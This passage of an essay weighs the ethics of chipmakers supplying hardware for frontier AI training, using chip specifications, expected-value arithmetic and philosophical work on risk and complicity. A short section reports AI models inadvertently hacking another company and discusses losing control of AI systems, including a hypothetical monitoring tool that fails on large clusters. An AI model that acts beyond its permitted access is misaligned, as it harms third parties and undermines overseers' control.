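A gaming card has thousands of arithmetic units, each of which does one small calculation at a time. Nvidia's first big departure from this design was the tensor core, a circuit that multiplies whole blocks of numbers, or matrices. According to Exxact (2025), a company that sells GPU servers, the first GPU to have tensor cores was the Tesla V100, a data-centre model from 2017. Google's TPUs rely on the same idea more heavily. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* explains that thousands of multipliers in a grid pass their results along to one another, so the chip doesn't have to keep fetching data from memory. Matrix units greatly speed up any program that consists mostly of matrix multiplication, but they take up chip area and do little for other programs.

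Chip designers also gained speed by using shorter numbers. The FP64 format stores each number in 64 bits, enough for about 16 decimal digits. FP4 uses four bits, so it can represent at most 16 values. Multipliers for short numbers are much smaller, so a chip can hold many more of them. AI models tolerate the rounding because their answers depend on billions of approximate parameters, and no single one matters much. Rounding can do more harm in a climate simulation, which calculates each moment from the one before, so small errors can grow over millions of steps.

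The largest models don't fit in one GPU's memory, so many GPUs have to share the work and constantly exchange results. Nvidia's NVL72 systems link 72 GPUs in a liquid-cooled rack that acts, in Nvidia's words, "as a single massive GPU". This helps with training and inference, and it can also help with large simulations. A hospital that needs only four GPUs wouldn't use most of the rack, but Nvidia still sells smaller systems, including boards with eight GPUs.

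### What happened to scientific computing

Nvidia designed the H100, which it released in 2022, for science as well as AI. Nvidia advertises special instructions that make it seven times faster than its predecessor at aligning DNA sequences. It also has high FP64 speed, which climate scientists and engineers need. Nvidia's specifications for later GPUs show how this changed:

| GPU | FP64 speed (trillion operations per second) | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 16-bit speed divided by FP64 speed |
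|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 990 | 15 |
| B200 | 37 | 2,250 | 61 |
| B300 | 1.25 | 2,250 | 1,800 |
| Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 121 |

The H100's 67 trillion operations per second applies only to matrix multiplication, and its speed for other FP64 arithmetic is 34 trillion. On that second measure the B200 was slightly faster than the H100, so the large drop came with the B300 (Blackwell Ultra), whose FP64 speed is 97% lower than the B200's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists slightly different figures, 40 trillion for the B200 and 1.39 trillion for the B300, but the drop is about the same. A simulation that did only FP64 arithmetic and took a day on a B200 would take about a month on a B300.

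In exchange, the B300 is 50% faster at 4-bit arithmetic and has 50% more memory, which Nvidia says helps with large-scale inference. Nvidia therefore made the chip much less useful for one benign purpose to improve it for AI, though not for frontier training in particular. Other scientific uses lost little, because the B300 is as fast as the B200 at 32-bit arithmetic, which is accurate enough for much medical imaging and many molecular simulations.

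Nvidia partly reversed the change with Rubin, its next generation of chips. At a supercomputing conference, Nvidia (2026) promoted Rubin's FP64 speed for climate modelling and fluid dynamics, and named three research centres that will build supercomputers with it. Nvidia also offers a four-GPU version for scientific work. Rubin roughly restores the H100's speed for ordinary FP64 arithmetic, but it is four times as fast as the H100 at the 16-bit arithmetic used for AI.

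Scientists can also use a substitute called emulation, which builds precise results out of less precise arithmetic. For example, someone who can multiply only two-digit numbers can still work out 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, and multiplying each part of the first by each part of the second. Adding the four products, with the right number of zeros, gives 7,006,652. The Ozaki scheme, a family of emulation methods, does something similar with matrices on tensor cores. Nvidia has added emulation to its standard mathematical software, and says a Rubin GPU can use it to multiply FP64 matrices at 200 trillion operations per second, six times the chip's native FP64 speed.

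Emulation speeds up matrix multiplication, which is only a small part of many simulations. According to *Ozaki scheme*, a set of technical notes on supercomputing, AMD is less enthusiastic about emulation than its rival Nvidia because the method needs a lot of extra memory. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* describes a project to determine when the method is safe and when its hidden overhead is too high. Some versions rely on 8-bit whole-number arithmetic, which Nvidia also cut back in the B300 and Rubin, so Imamura (2026) proposes a version that uses another 8-bit format. Scientists can still use chips designed for AI, but they have to adapt their methods each time a new design changes which operations run fast.

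### Google's training chip

Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs in April 2026 as two chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. It was the first generation with a separate chip for each job, according to Quartz. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, compare their specifications:

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Large-scale pre-training, the first stage of training | Running models, and the later stages of training |
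| Peak 4-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 12,600 | 10,100 |
| Memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Speed of reading memory | 6,528 GB per second | 8,601 GB per second |
| Fast memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips in one closely linked group | 9,600 | Up to 1,152 |

The 8t is only 25% faster than the 8i at arithmetic, but it is much more specialised in how many chips can work together. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, one network can link more than 134,000 of these chips, and Google's software can spread a single training run over more than a million of them in several clusters.

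Link speed matters because training can spend 30% of its time moving data, according to xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8*. Google says its new network has up to four times the bandwidth of the previous one. Links four times as fast would cut the transfer time in a 100-day run from 30 days to seven and a half, so the run would finish more than three weeks sooner.

The training run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example took just under five months on 20,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic. If an 8t performs 8-bit arithmetic at half its 4-bit speed, and chips in a large run again reach 40% of their peak, 9,600 8t chips would finish the same run in about 48 days, and 134,000 would finish it in about three and a half days. Some of this gain comes from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic.

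The 8t's network is less suitable than the 8i's for answering users quickly. Its chips form a three-dimensional grid in which each chip connects to its neighbours, and the two ends of each row are joined to form a ring. This is efficient when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, as in much of training. But in a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, a message between the two most distant chips takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The 8i's network needs at most seven for the same number of chips, so a user waits less for each part of an answer.

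Amazon's Trainium line has become less specialised. Amazon named it after training and sold another chip, Inferentia, for inference, but it now promotes Trainium for both. Anthropic uses Trainium to train and run Claude. Amazon's Trainium3 systems closely link 144 chips, far fewer than the 9,600 in Google's, although Amazon can join many of these systems into a larger cluster. Anthropic announced in November 2024 that it was working with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, to design future generations of Trainium.

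### What the design reveals about the maker

Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, wrote that the 8t "is built to reduce the frontier model development cycle from months to weeks" (Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*). Forge's question about a product's primary purpose favoured the maker of an ordinary GPU, but it is less favourable to Google here. Google can't claim to be indifferent among the chip's lawful uses because it has announced which one the chip is for.

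Co-design is better evidence of a chip's purpose than advertising is. Marketers may exaggerate what a product is for, but engineers who work with a frontier laboratory make expensive choices years in advance to suit the models it expects to train. Google designed both chips with Google DeepMind, its own AI laboratory. By Vahdat's account, it chose the bandwidth of the 8t's network to meet the needs of training trillion-parameter models. A chipmaker that knows this much about its customer's plans has to consider the risks when it designs the chip, before anyone orders it.

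When Google DeepMind trains a model on the 8t, Google is both supplier and developer, so it can't attribute any harm to a separate buyer. When Google or Amazon supplies chips to Anthropic, its position is more like Nvidia's, because another company decides what to train and how carefully.

None of this proves that the maker wants anything bad. A company that builds printing presses wants people to print things, but that doesn't mean it wants them to print libel. A chip's design can show that its maker expects and wants frontier training, but we need a separate argument to decide whether frontier training is wrong.

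Most kinds of training are also not frontier training. Google Cloud's customers include Nuro, which trains models for driverless vehicles, and Lightricks, which trained a video model with 13 billion parameters. Quartz reports that all 17 of the US Energy Department's national laboratories run AI software on TPUs. The 8t has a special unit for looking up items in very large tables, which is useful for recommending videos and products as well as for language models.

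However, most of these projects don't need the features that make the 8t unusual. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, its 2023 weather-forecasting model, on 32 TPUs in about four weeks. A weather laboratory would benefit from a faster or cheaper chip, but it would gain nothing from connecting 134,000 of them. Very few organisations other than frontier developers run a single job that large. The network is therefore much stronger evidence of specialisation than the chip is.

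Google's later products support this distinction. In November 2026 it announced the TPU 8tx. *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, which Google designed for frontier training. Google sells the 8tx mainly for inference, though it describes the chip as "also great for small-scale training". The intended buyers are governments and regulated businesses, such as banks, that have sensitive data. Google adapted the chip to run these customers' models by giving it a different host processor and the same type of network as the 8i. A computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and the 8tx keeps the decrypted data in an isolated part of the hardware (Dotson, 2026, *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*).

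The 8i is described as an inference chip, but Google Cloud also recommends it for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that frontier developers depend on. A supplier that sold only 8i chips would therefore still be contributing to new frontier models.

TPUs do narrow the general-purpose defence in another way. They don't render video games and are a poor choice for simulations that need FP64, so Google can't appeal to gamers or most climate modellers as Nvidia can. The benign uses Google can cite are nearly all uses of AI, though there are plenty of them. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, recalls that Google first designed TPUs for needs such as voice recognition and translation, and puts the number of customers today at nearly 100, including retailers and universities.

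### How much value would remain?

Hardware can be partly specialised, so a yes-or-no test of whether it is general-purpose will often mislead. A graded test is to ask how much of a product's value would remain if developers stopped frontier training but people kept using existing models and training smaller ones. Frontier training here includes both the final training runs and the experiments behind them.

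If it could not be used for AI training, a gaming card would keep almost all its value, and an H100 would keep most of its value because it can still run models and simulations. A B300 would probably keep most of its value too, but mainly for inference. By the earlier estimate, five leading developers used a fifth to a quarter of the world's AI computing for research and development, which suggests that at least three-quarters of the present use of AI chips could continue.

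Inference is often limited by how quickly a chip can read its memory. The 8t, which is designed for training, reads its memory at 76% of the speed of the 8i, which is designed for inference. For such work, the 8t might therefore be roughly three-quarters as useful as the 8i, and somewhat less useful where its slower network matters. It would do better on tasks limited by arithmetic.

A whole cluster would do worse on this test than its chips alone. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on training chips and $2 billion on a network that lets them all work on one job. If frontier training stopped, the chips might keep 75% of their value, or $6 billion, and the network 10%, or $200 million. The cluster would keep $6.2 billion, or 62% of its original value. These figures are invented, but they show why the test's result can differ between parts of a single order. Engineering work to tune one laboratory's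 next frontier run would keep almost no value.

Value here has to mean usefulness rather than resale price, because if every frontier developer sold its spare chips at once, prices would collapse and even an H100 would look specialised. The estimate also depends on how long the stop lasts. Customers would keep using existing models at first, but demand for inference might grow more slowly if nobody released better ones.

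A high score doesn't make every sale acceptable, since a laboratory's H100s contribute just as much to its next frontier run however other customers use theirs. A high score also weakens the excuse that a chipmaker can't afford to refuse a frontier developer. If a chip would keep most of its value without frontier training, its maker has other customers and can more easily turn down a laboratory it considers reckless. The maker of a low-scoring product would lose much more by refusing, but would also have little basis for calling the product general-purpose.

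## Can mostly benign uses outweigh a small share of catastrophic ones?

A chipmaker that could turn down a frontier laboratory and keep its other customers still has to decide whether it should. The doctrine of double effect requires the good a sale does to be proportionate to the harm it risks, but provides no method for comparing them. The usual method is to calculate the expected value by multiplying each possible good or harm by its probability and adding up the results, counting harms as negative. A coin bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $5 = $2.50.

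### Expected value and dual use

Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, imagines a scientist who is deciding whether to investigate how a flu virus could become able to spread between people through the air. Her results would have a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of enabling a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people. That leaves four possibilities:

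| What happens | Probability | Lives saved minus lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 47.5% | 5,000 |
| Attack, no vaccine | 2.5% | −100,000 |
| Both | 2.5% | −95,000 |
| Neither | 47.5% | 0 |

Multiplying each number of lives by its probability and adding the results gives an expected net loss of 2,500 lives. Abandoning the project would give zero, so the scientist should abandon it, even though the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack. The project would break even only if the chance of an attack fell to 2.5%.

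Douglas turns this into a procedure with five steps:

1. List the possible outcomes of each course of action.
2. Work out the ways in which those outcomes could combine.
3. Give each combination a value and a probability.
4. Calculate the expected value of each course of action.
5. Choose the course with the highest expected value.

In practice, someone else might make the same discovery if the scientist held back. She would then be choosing between two gambles rather than between a gamble and a certainty, and a chip supplier with rivals faces the same kind of choice.

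Douglas considers six objections and asks how much of the procedure would survive if they succeeded, without deciding whether they do. One is that no single scale measures everything that matters about an outcome, and another is that people often have little evidence for the probabilities. Douglas thinks the scientist could still calculate if she treats the answer as an imperfect guide. For example, she could count years of healthy life and separately consider how much privacy people would lose to new security measures after an attack.

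People also make biased estimates, and careful calculation takes time and money. Douglas replies that the best action could still be the one with the highest expected value, even if explicit calculation is a poor way to find it. Scientists might follow a simple rule in ordinary cases and leave hard ones to a committee. If people tend to underestimate the probability of very bad outcomes, the committee could give those outcomes extra weight.

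The remaining objections deny that the action with the highest expected value is always right. A cautious person may prefer a guaranteed zero to an even chance of gaining or losing 100. It may also matter whether someone causes a harm or merely allows it, and whether another person makes the final decision to cause it. Douglas suggests starting from expected value and asking for an argument before departing from it. For instance, someone who thinks intentions matter can add a weight for them to the sum, but then has to say how large it is.

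### A trade of 1,000 sales

Suppose a supplier makes 1,000 sales, each doing one unit of good. 950 of them pose no danger. The other 50 together create a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would do 1,000,000 units of harm.

The expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units. This cancels the good done by all 1,000 sales, so the trade as a whole has an expected value of zero. Without the 50 risky sales, it would have an expected value of 950. The risky sales do 50 units of good and 1,000 units of expected harm, so their expected value is −950.

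If the supplier can refuse the 50 risky sales and still make the other 950, the uses are separable, and the 95% benign share does not justify making the 50. The benign sales will go ahead whatever the supplier decides about the risky ones, so they can't be a reason for either choice. Let *B* be the number of benign sales, *R* the number of risky sales, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss. Selling to everyone is worth *B* + *R* − *pL*, and selling only to the benign buyers is worth *B*. The difference is *R* − *pL*, which does not depend on *B*.

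The benign sales do count if the supplier can't tell the buyers apart and must either serve all of them or close. It then has to compare *B* + *R* − *pL* with zero. With the original numbers the two choices are equally good, but another 100 benign sales would justify staying open.

The next table varies the numbers. The last three columns give expected values.

| Change | Benign sales | Risky sales | Chance of catastrophe | All sales | Benign sales only | Risky sales only |
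|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 0.1% | 0 | 950 | −950 |
| Higher chance | 950 | 50 | 0.2% | −1,000 | 950 | −1,950 |
| Lower chance | 950 | 50 | 0.01% | 900 | 950 | −50 |
| Much lower chance | 950 | 50 | 0.004% | 960 | 950 | 10 |
| More benign buyers | 9,950 | 50 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,950 | −950 |
| Same chance, more risky buyers | 500 | 500 | 0.1% | 0 | 500 | −500 |

Changing the probability of catastrophe changes the value of the risky sales and of the whole trade. Adding benign buyers raises the value of the whole trade but leaves the value of the risky sales unchanged. In the last row, the benign share falls to 50%, but the risky sales are worth more than before because they do ten times as much good for the same danger. This assumes that the extra risky sales add no danger. If each added as much danger as each of the original 50, the chance of catastrophe would rise to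 1% and the expected loss to 10,000.

The risky sales are worth making only if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.005%, while the whole trade is worth having if it is below 0.1%. If the chance is between those figures, the trade does more good than harm but would do better without the risky sales. The upper figure is 20 times the lower because one sale in 20 is risky. If only one in 200 were risky, the upper figure would be 200 times the lower. A large benign share therefore makes it easier for a supplier to run a business that does more good than harm overall while still making sales that do net harm.

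Many real cases are partly separable, because refusing some buyers burdens others. The supplier may have to question its customers, or may lose income that would have paid for better products. With the original numbers, refusing the 50 would be worthwhile even if it meant losing almost all the benign sales, but with a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, it would be worthwhile only if it meant losing fewer than 50 benign sales.

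Refusing to sell may also not remove the whole risk. If a rival could replace 60% of the refused supply, as in the earlier example, and the danger and the benefit both fell in proportion, refusing would prevent 400 units of expected harm and give up 20 units of good. The supplier might reply that the harm would be mainly the buyer's doing and should count for less. But with the original numbers and no rival, the supplier would have to count the harm at a twentieth of its size for the 50 sales to break even.

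All of this assumes that the risky sales have the same value as the others. Frontier developers would say their work does far more good than an ordinary use of a chip. If they are right, *R* should be much larger.

### Why percentages mislead

The share of uses that are benign counts a game and a catastrophe as one use each, so it doesn't measure how large a harm might be. It can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to danger.

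Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives an example in which 1,000 people are exposed to each of three chemicals. The first raises the rate of a rare liver cancer from almost zero to 0.5%, the second raises leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%, and the third raises lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%. Each chemical causes five extra cases, which make up nearly all of the liver cancers, a third of the leukaemias and less than a twentieth of the lung cancers. Researchers couldn't distinguish the extra lung cancers from chance. Hansson concludes that an undetectable harm may still be serious. The example also shows that the same amount of harm can be a large or small percentage of a total, depending on what else the total includes.

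The supplier with 9,000 new benign customers could truthfully say that the risky share of its sales had fallen from 5% to 0.5%, but the chance of catastrophe would still be 0.1%. If it also doubled its risky sales to 100, and the chance of catastrophe doubled with them to 0.2%, the risky share would be about 1%, which is still only about a fifth of the original share.

Judging suppliers by percentages can also be unfair to them. Frontier developers' research uses a large share of the world's AI computing, but that would be no reason for concern if the research were safe.

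How people group their decisions can have a similar effect. Hansson points out that officials may give protecting workers from radiation a different priority depending on whether they consider it alongside other radiation hazards or other workplace hazards. Similarly, a chipmaker will find a net benefit more easily if it judges its frontier contracts together with its gaming sales than if it judges the contracts separately. A supplier that can make these decisions separately should also judge them separately.

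### Rare events and unknown uses

Although the original trade has an expected value of zero, the supplier has a 99.9% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 0.1% chance of doing 999,000 units of net harm.

Hansson thinks expected value is most convincing when the events are common. If compulsory seat belts reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people a year will actually survive. But suppose officials must choose between a 0.1% chance of killing 50 people and a 10% chance of killing one. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but nobody can know which option will kill fewer people. Good and bad luck may even out if officials apply the same rule to many such decisions. Hansson argues that this can't happen with the most extreme events, such as a nuclear war. A supporter of expected value could reply that the supplier still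 has to choose, and that it would be strange to ignore the probabilities just because the event can happen only once.

The probabilities may be little better than guesses. Michael Smithson, a psychologist writing in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, explains that the probabilities people give depend on how they divide up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about three greyhounds might give each a one-third chance of winning. If she then remembers that dogs can tie, she has seven possible results and might give each result a one-seventh chance, although she has learned nothing about the dogs. Similarly, a supplier with no evidence could make a catastrophe look less likely by dividing the harmless outcomes into more categories.

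People also tend to underestimate whatever they put under "other". In a study Smithson describes, people estimated the chances of different reasons for a car not starting. They gave a cause a higher probability when it was listed by name than when it was left in a general category. A supplier that lists games, scans, weather forecasts and "other uses" may therefore give too little weight to the uses it hasn't thought of. Some of those could be beneficial. Number theory, once a standard example of useless mathematics, is now used in cryptography.

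One remedy Smithson suggests is to ask two groups of experts. One group estimates the chance of any harmful consequence. The other estimates the chance of each harmful consequence on a list, including a category for unexpected ones. Adding up the second group's estimates will probably give a higher figure than the first group's, and the two figures make a defensible range.

A supplier can sometimes make a decision with only a range of probabilities. If the experts put the chance of catastrophe between 0.01% and 0.08%, the supplier in the original example should refuse the 50 sales if it can, and otherwise stay in business. A range of 0.001% to 1% is too wide to determine whether it should refuse the sales or whether it should stay in business. The supplier should also expect the experts' range to be too narrow. Smithson reports that when people give a range they are 90% sure of, it typically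 contains the right answer less than half the time.

Smithson also shows why it helps to have more than two options. Suppose the only choices are to ban a kind of research or leave it alone, and a ban would prevent all misuse. The best result, free research without misuse, is worth 1, and the worst, free research with misuse, is worth 0. If a ban is worth 0.7, it is better only when the chance of misuse is above 30%. Anyone who wants a ban at a 1% risk must value it above 0.99, almost as highly as free research without misuse.

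A milder restriction avoids this difficulty. In one of Smithson's examples, a ban is worth about 0.69, while regulation is worth 0.99 without misuse and 0.1 with it. The best choice is then to leave the research alone if the odds against misuse exceed 10 to 1, regulate it if they are between 10 to 1 and 2 to 1, and ban it if they are lower. Someone can therefore be quite cautious about misuse and still think a ban would do great damage. For a chip supplier, refusing only the risky buyers is a similar middle option, and a critic can support it while valuing games and medical scans as highly as the supplier does.

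### Risks to people who do not benefit

Adding up benefits and harms lets one person's gain offset a danger to someone else. *Dual-use decision making* objects that multiplying benefits and harms by their likelihood neglects important social considerations, and Hansson makes a similar complaint about professional risk analysis.

Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only available repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Expected deaths are 0.9 if they send the repairman and 10 if they release the gas. Hansson claims that a rational person could refuse to sacrifice the repairman, even though sending him would minimise expected deaths, but does not claim that the managers must release the gas.

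Hansson proposes starting instead from everyone's right not to face risks from other people's actions, and asking when something overrides it. The right can't be absolute. If people needed everyone's consent before imposing any risk, each resident of a town could stop all the others from driving, and anyone could stop a neighbour from burning coal. He writes that such a rule "would make human society impossible".

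One response is to ignore risks below some threshold, but theories of rights have trouble explaining where to put it. Hansson cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who observed that a tradition in which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights has no obvious place for a minimum. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) finds serious practical problems with both the threshold and an alternative that sometimes lets people infringe a right if they compensate those affected. Compensation would be especially inadequate for a catastrophe that left few or no survivors.

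Hansson's own solution is to look at the whole system of risks that people impose on each other. I may endanger you by driving if you may endanger me in the same way and we both gain from the arrangement. The exchange can also be indirect, as when you live near a factory whose products only I use and I live near one whose products only you use. But the system must also be fair, because everyone could gain a little even in a society that gives nearly all the benefits to a protected upper class and nearly all the danger to its workers. Hansson therefore concludes that nobody should have to face a risk unless it is part of an equitable system that works to their advantage.

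The comparison with driving is a good answer to anyone who thinks a chip supplier needs every person's permission, but it doesn't give the supplier general permission either. Drivers both impose and accept the risks of the road, whereas very few people train frontier models. If that training could cause a global catastrophe, it would endanger even people who never use AI and own no shares in the companies that build it. The supplier would have to explain what those people gain from the frontier sales, perhaps through medical research or economic growth.

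### Small risks to many people

Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, also opposes simply adding up benefits and harms. It permits any act allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints without combining them, so a million people's mild headaches can't outweigh one person's death.

Almost every useful activity eventually kills somebody, so contractualists have to decide what counts as a complaint about risk. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante view, which compares people's prospects before anyone knows who will suffer. Suppose a product gives each of eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, along with benefits that make the risk worth taking. On the ex ante view, nobody has a strong complaint, even though about 8,000 people would probably die if the risks were independent.

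The rival ex post view compares how people actually fare. Each of the 8,000 would die if the product were sold, while each of the others would lose only modest benefits if it were forbidden. An ex post contractualist would therefore seem to have to forbid the product, and many ordinary activities for the same reason.

In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen finds problems with both views. The ex ante view gives too much weight to whether people know who the victims will be. If someone discovered the names of the 8,000 in advance, those people would have overwhelming complaints, although no more people would die. Suikkanen proposes that contractualists consider both the harm people suffer and the risks they live under. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante view can't explain why the eventual victims of a risky practice should receive compensation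 when the risk was acceptable to each of them beforehand.

The ex ante view is the most favorable to chip suppliers, but only where each person's prospects improve. A patient who needs a new medicine might gain more from frontier AI than she loses from a small extra risk. A healthy person who has no use for AI might lose on balance, and the patient's benefits can't offset his complaint. The view also treats a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies together the same as eight billion separate one-in-a-million chances, because each person's prospects are the same in both cases. Anyone who thinks the first is much worse needs a reason from outside this view.

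### Can a good deed cancel a risk?

A supplier might admit that its frontier sales are risky but argue that it makes up for them elsewhere, perhaps by giving chips to hospitals. Barry and Cullity (2021) studied this kind of argument for people who emit greenhouse gases and pay to offset them. They think one action can cancel the risk of another, but only under strict conditions.

In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity imagine boaters whose motors release a toxin into a river, endangering people downstream. Meg runs a machine that removes as much toxin as her boat adds. Nobody's prospects are worse than if she had stayed at home, so she imposes no extra risk. Greg pollutes the same river but cleans a different one. He has made one group of people less safe and another group safer, and Barry and Cullity don't see how helping the second group can justify endangering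 the first.

A chip supplier that cites its hospital sales as an offset is more like Greg than Meg. Patients gain from the scans, but people who never need one face the frontier risk without benefiting. Barry and Cullity also give no credit for reducing a risk that someone already had a duty to reduce. If the people downstream had paid Greg to clean their river, he couldn't count that work as an offset for his boating. By the same reasoning, a chip supplier can't count filling a hospital's order as an offset, because the hospital paid for it.

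The closest equivalent to Meg's machine would be for the supplier to pay for safety work that reduced the danger to everyone by as much as the supplier's sales increased it. The reduction would be very difficult to measure, and it would have to come before any catastrophe. Barry and Cullity find that a year's delay in buying carbon offsets matters little, because emissions do their harm over more than 1,000 years. But safety research that produced results a year after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent it.

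Suppliers often say that if they didn't sell to a laboratory, a less careful company would. Barry and Cullity would not let someone offset a risk by preventing another person from imposing the same one. The Conversation's *Big business greenwash or a climate saviour?* compares this to a mining company that pays another not to release mercury into the groundwater and then releases some itself. The company takes over the other's wrongdoing without reducing the danger. Byrne (2022) distinguishes increasing the risk that someone will die from running the risk of being the one who kills them. In one example, a woman swaps a revolver with four bullets in eight chambers for one with four in six. She increases the risk that a man will die, but there is no risk that she will kill him. A chipmaker that displaces a rival may do the reverse, leaving the overall risk unchanged but making it more likely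 that its own chips are involved.

Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, thinks Barry and Cullity are too strict. He imagines a river that already contains 1,000 units of toxin. A boater, whose trip will add 100 more, has a neighbour who plans to add another 100. The boater can:

- spend $100 on removing 100 units, which leaves 1,100 in the river after both trips;
- pay the neighbour $50 to stay at home, which also leaves 1,100;
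- pay the neighbour $50 and spend $50 on removing 50 units, which leaves 1,050.

The people downstream would prefer the third plan, but Barry and Cullity's conditions allow only the first. Berkey would require the boater to spend at least as much as it would cost to remove all his own pollution, in whatever way reduces the danger most. He shouldn't get a cheaper trip just because his neighbour was planning to do wrong. By this standard, a chip supplier could get some credit for keeping a reckless rival out of the market, but only if it spent what full protection would have cost.

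### The special weight of extinction

Some philosophers think human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent all future generations. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that killed 99% of people and one that killed everyone would be much greater than the difference between peace and the war that killed 99%. In the 1,000-sale example, this view is a reason to make *L* larger. If extinction counts as a loss of 10,000,000 units instead of 1,000,000, the 50 risky sales are worth making only if the chance of extinction is below one in 200,000.

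Contractualists find this harder to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on contractualism notes that if humanity dies out, there are no future people who could reject the principle that allowed it to happen. The people alive at the time could still complain about their own deaths, but those complaints would give extinction no more weight than any other disaster that killed as many people.

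Giving extinction infinite weight also causes trouble for expected value, because any chance of it would outweigh every ordinary benefit. A supplier would have to refuse to sell chips to a hospital because of a one-in-a-trillion chance that they ended up in a dangerous project. Yet the supplier might also be wrong to refuse, since the hospital's work could have a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a deadly pandemic. A finite weight avoids this problem, but people who accept one still have to apply it consistently, including to any extinction risk that frontier AI might help prevent.

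## What if the risky use is itself mostly beneficial?

Frontier developers train models that write software, prove theorems and help biologists look for medicines. A chip sold to one of these developers may therefore do far more good than it does in the example of 1,000 sales, even if frontier training carries a small chance of catastrophe.

In nested dual use, the risky use of an input is itself an activity with mostly good results. Vaccine manufacturing is an older example. A company that sells egg incubators to a factory growing flu virus for vaccines helps save lives but also adds to the risk that a virus escapes. Its other customers use the incubators to hatch chickens, which contributes to neither that benefit nor that risk.

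### Misuse and loss of control

One danger is that people will misuse a model. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they expect threats to hospitals and water treatment plants. Misuse requires an attacker, and a developer can reduce the danger by refusing certain requests or customers.

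A model may also do harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. The gravest such danger is losing control of an AI system altogether. Turning away dishonest customers would not prevent that, since a model could do the harm before it has any customers.

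Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. They grade contributions partly by how close they are to the wrong and how reversible they are. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the criminal has plainly committed a wrong, and the developer is one step away from it and the chipmaker two. If a model does the harm by itself, there is no criminal, and whether the developer has done wrong depends on whether the training was worth the risk and how carefully the developer carried it out.

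### Complicity without a wrongdoer

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner held that accomplices make their difference through principals, the people who commit the wrong. So if the frontier developer acts permissibly, the supplier has no wrong to share in, as under the Catholic rules on cooperation. This is a better argument than the general-purpose defence because it concerns the frontier sale itself. It would apply equally to a company with no gamers or hospitals among its customers.

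But people can be answerable for a risk without being anyone's accomplice. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, imagines a man who wants an innocent enemy dead. In one version, he asks a friend to kill the enemy and thinks there is a 60% chance the friend will do it. In the other, he builds a killing machine that works 60% of the time. The enemy dies in both versions. Bazargan-Forward argues that the man is liable on the same basis in each, because he culpably caused a death. The machine is not a wrongdoer, so his liability can't depend on a second wrongdoer.

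This pair of cases doesn't show that a chip supplier is at fault, because the man wants his enemy dead and has no justification for risking that death. If frontier training is worth its risk, the supplier and the developer share a justification. The supplier alone can be at fault only if its position differs from the developer's in some relevant way.

The supplier might know more than its customer. Suppose its engineers discover at one laboratory that a monitoring tool fails on very large clusters, and then help a second laboratory use the same tool without mentioning the fault. If the second laboratory loses control of a model because the tool failed, the supplier is to blame rather than the laboratory, which took reasonable care given the evidence it had.

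A supplier may also contribute to many risks that are acceptable individually but not together. Suppose ten laboratories train similar models, each with a 0.01% chance of causing the catastrophe in the earlier example. Each would do 300 units of good if it worked alone, against an expected loss of 100. But if they mostly make the same discoveries, all ten together might do only 600 units of good, against an expected loss of about 1,000. A laboratory may be blameless if it doesn't know its rivals' plans, but a company that supplies all ten can see the total. Barrera's *Corporate Complicity in Economic Wrongdoing or in Collective Harms* distinguishes a firm's contribution to a collective harm from its help with someone else's wrongdoing, and this case is a collective harm.

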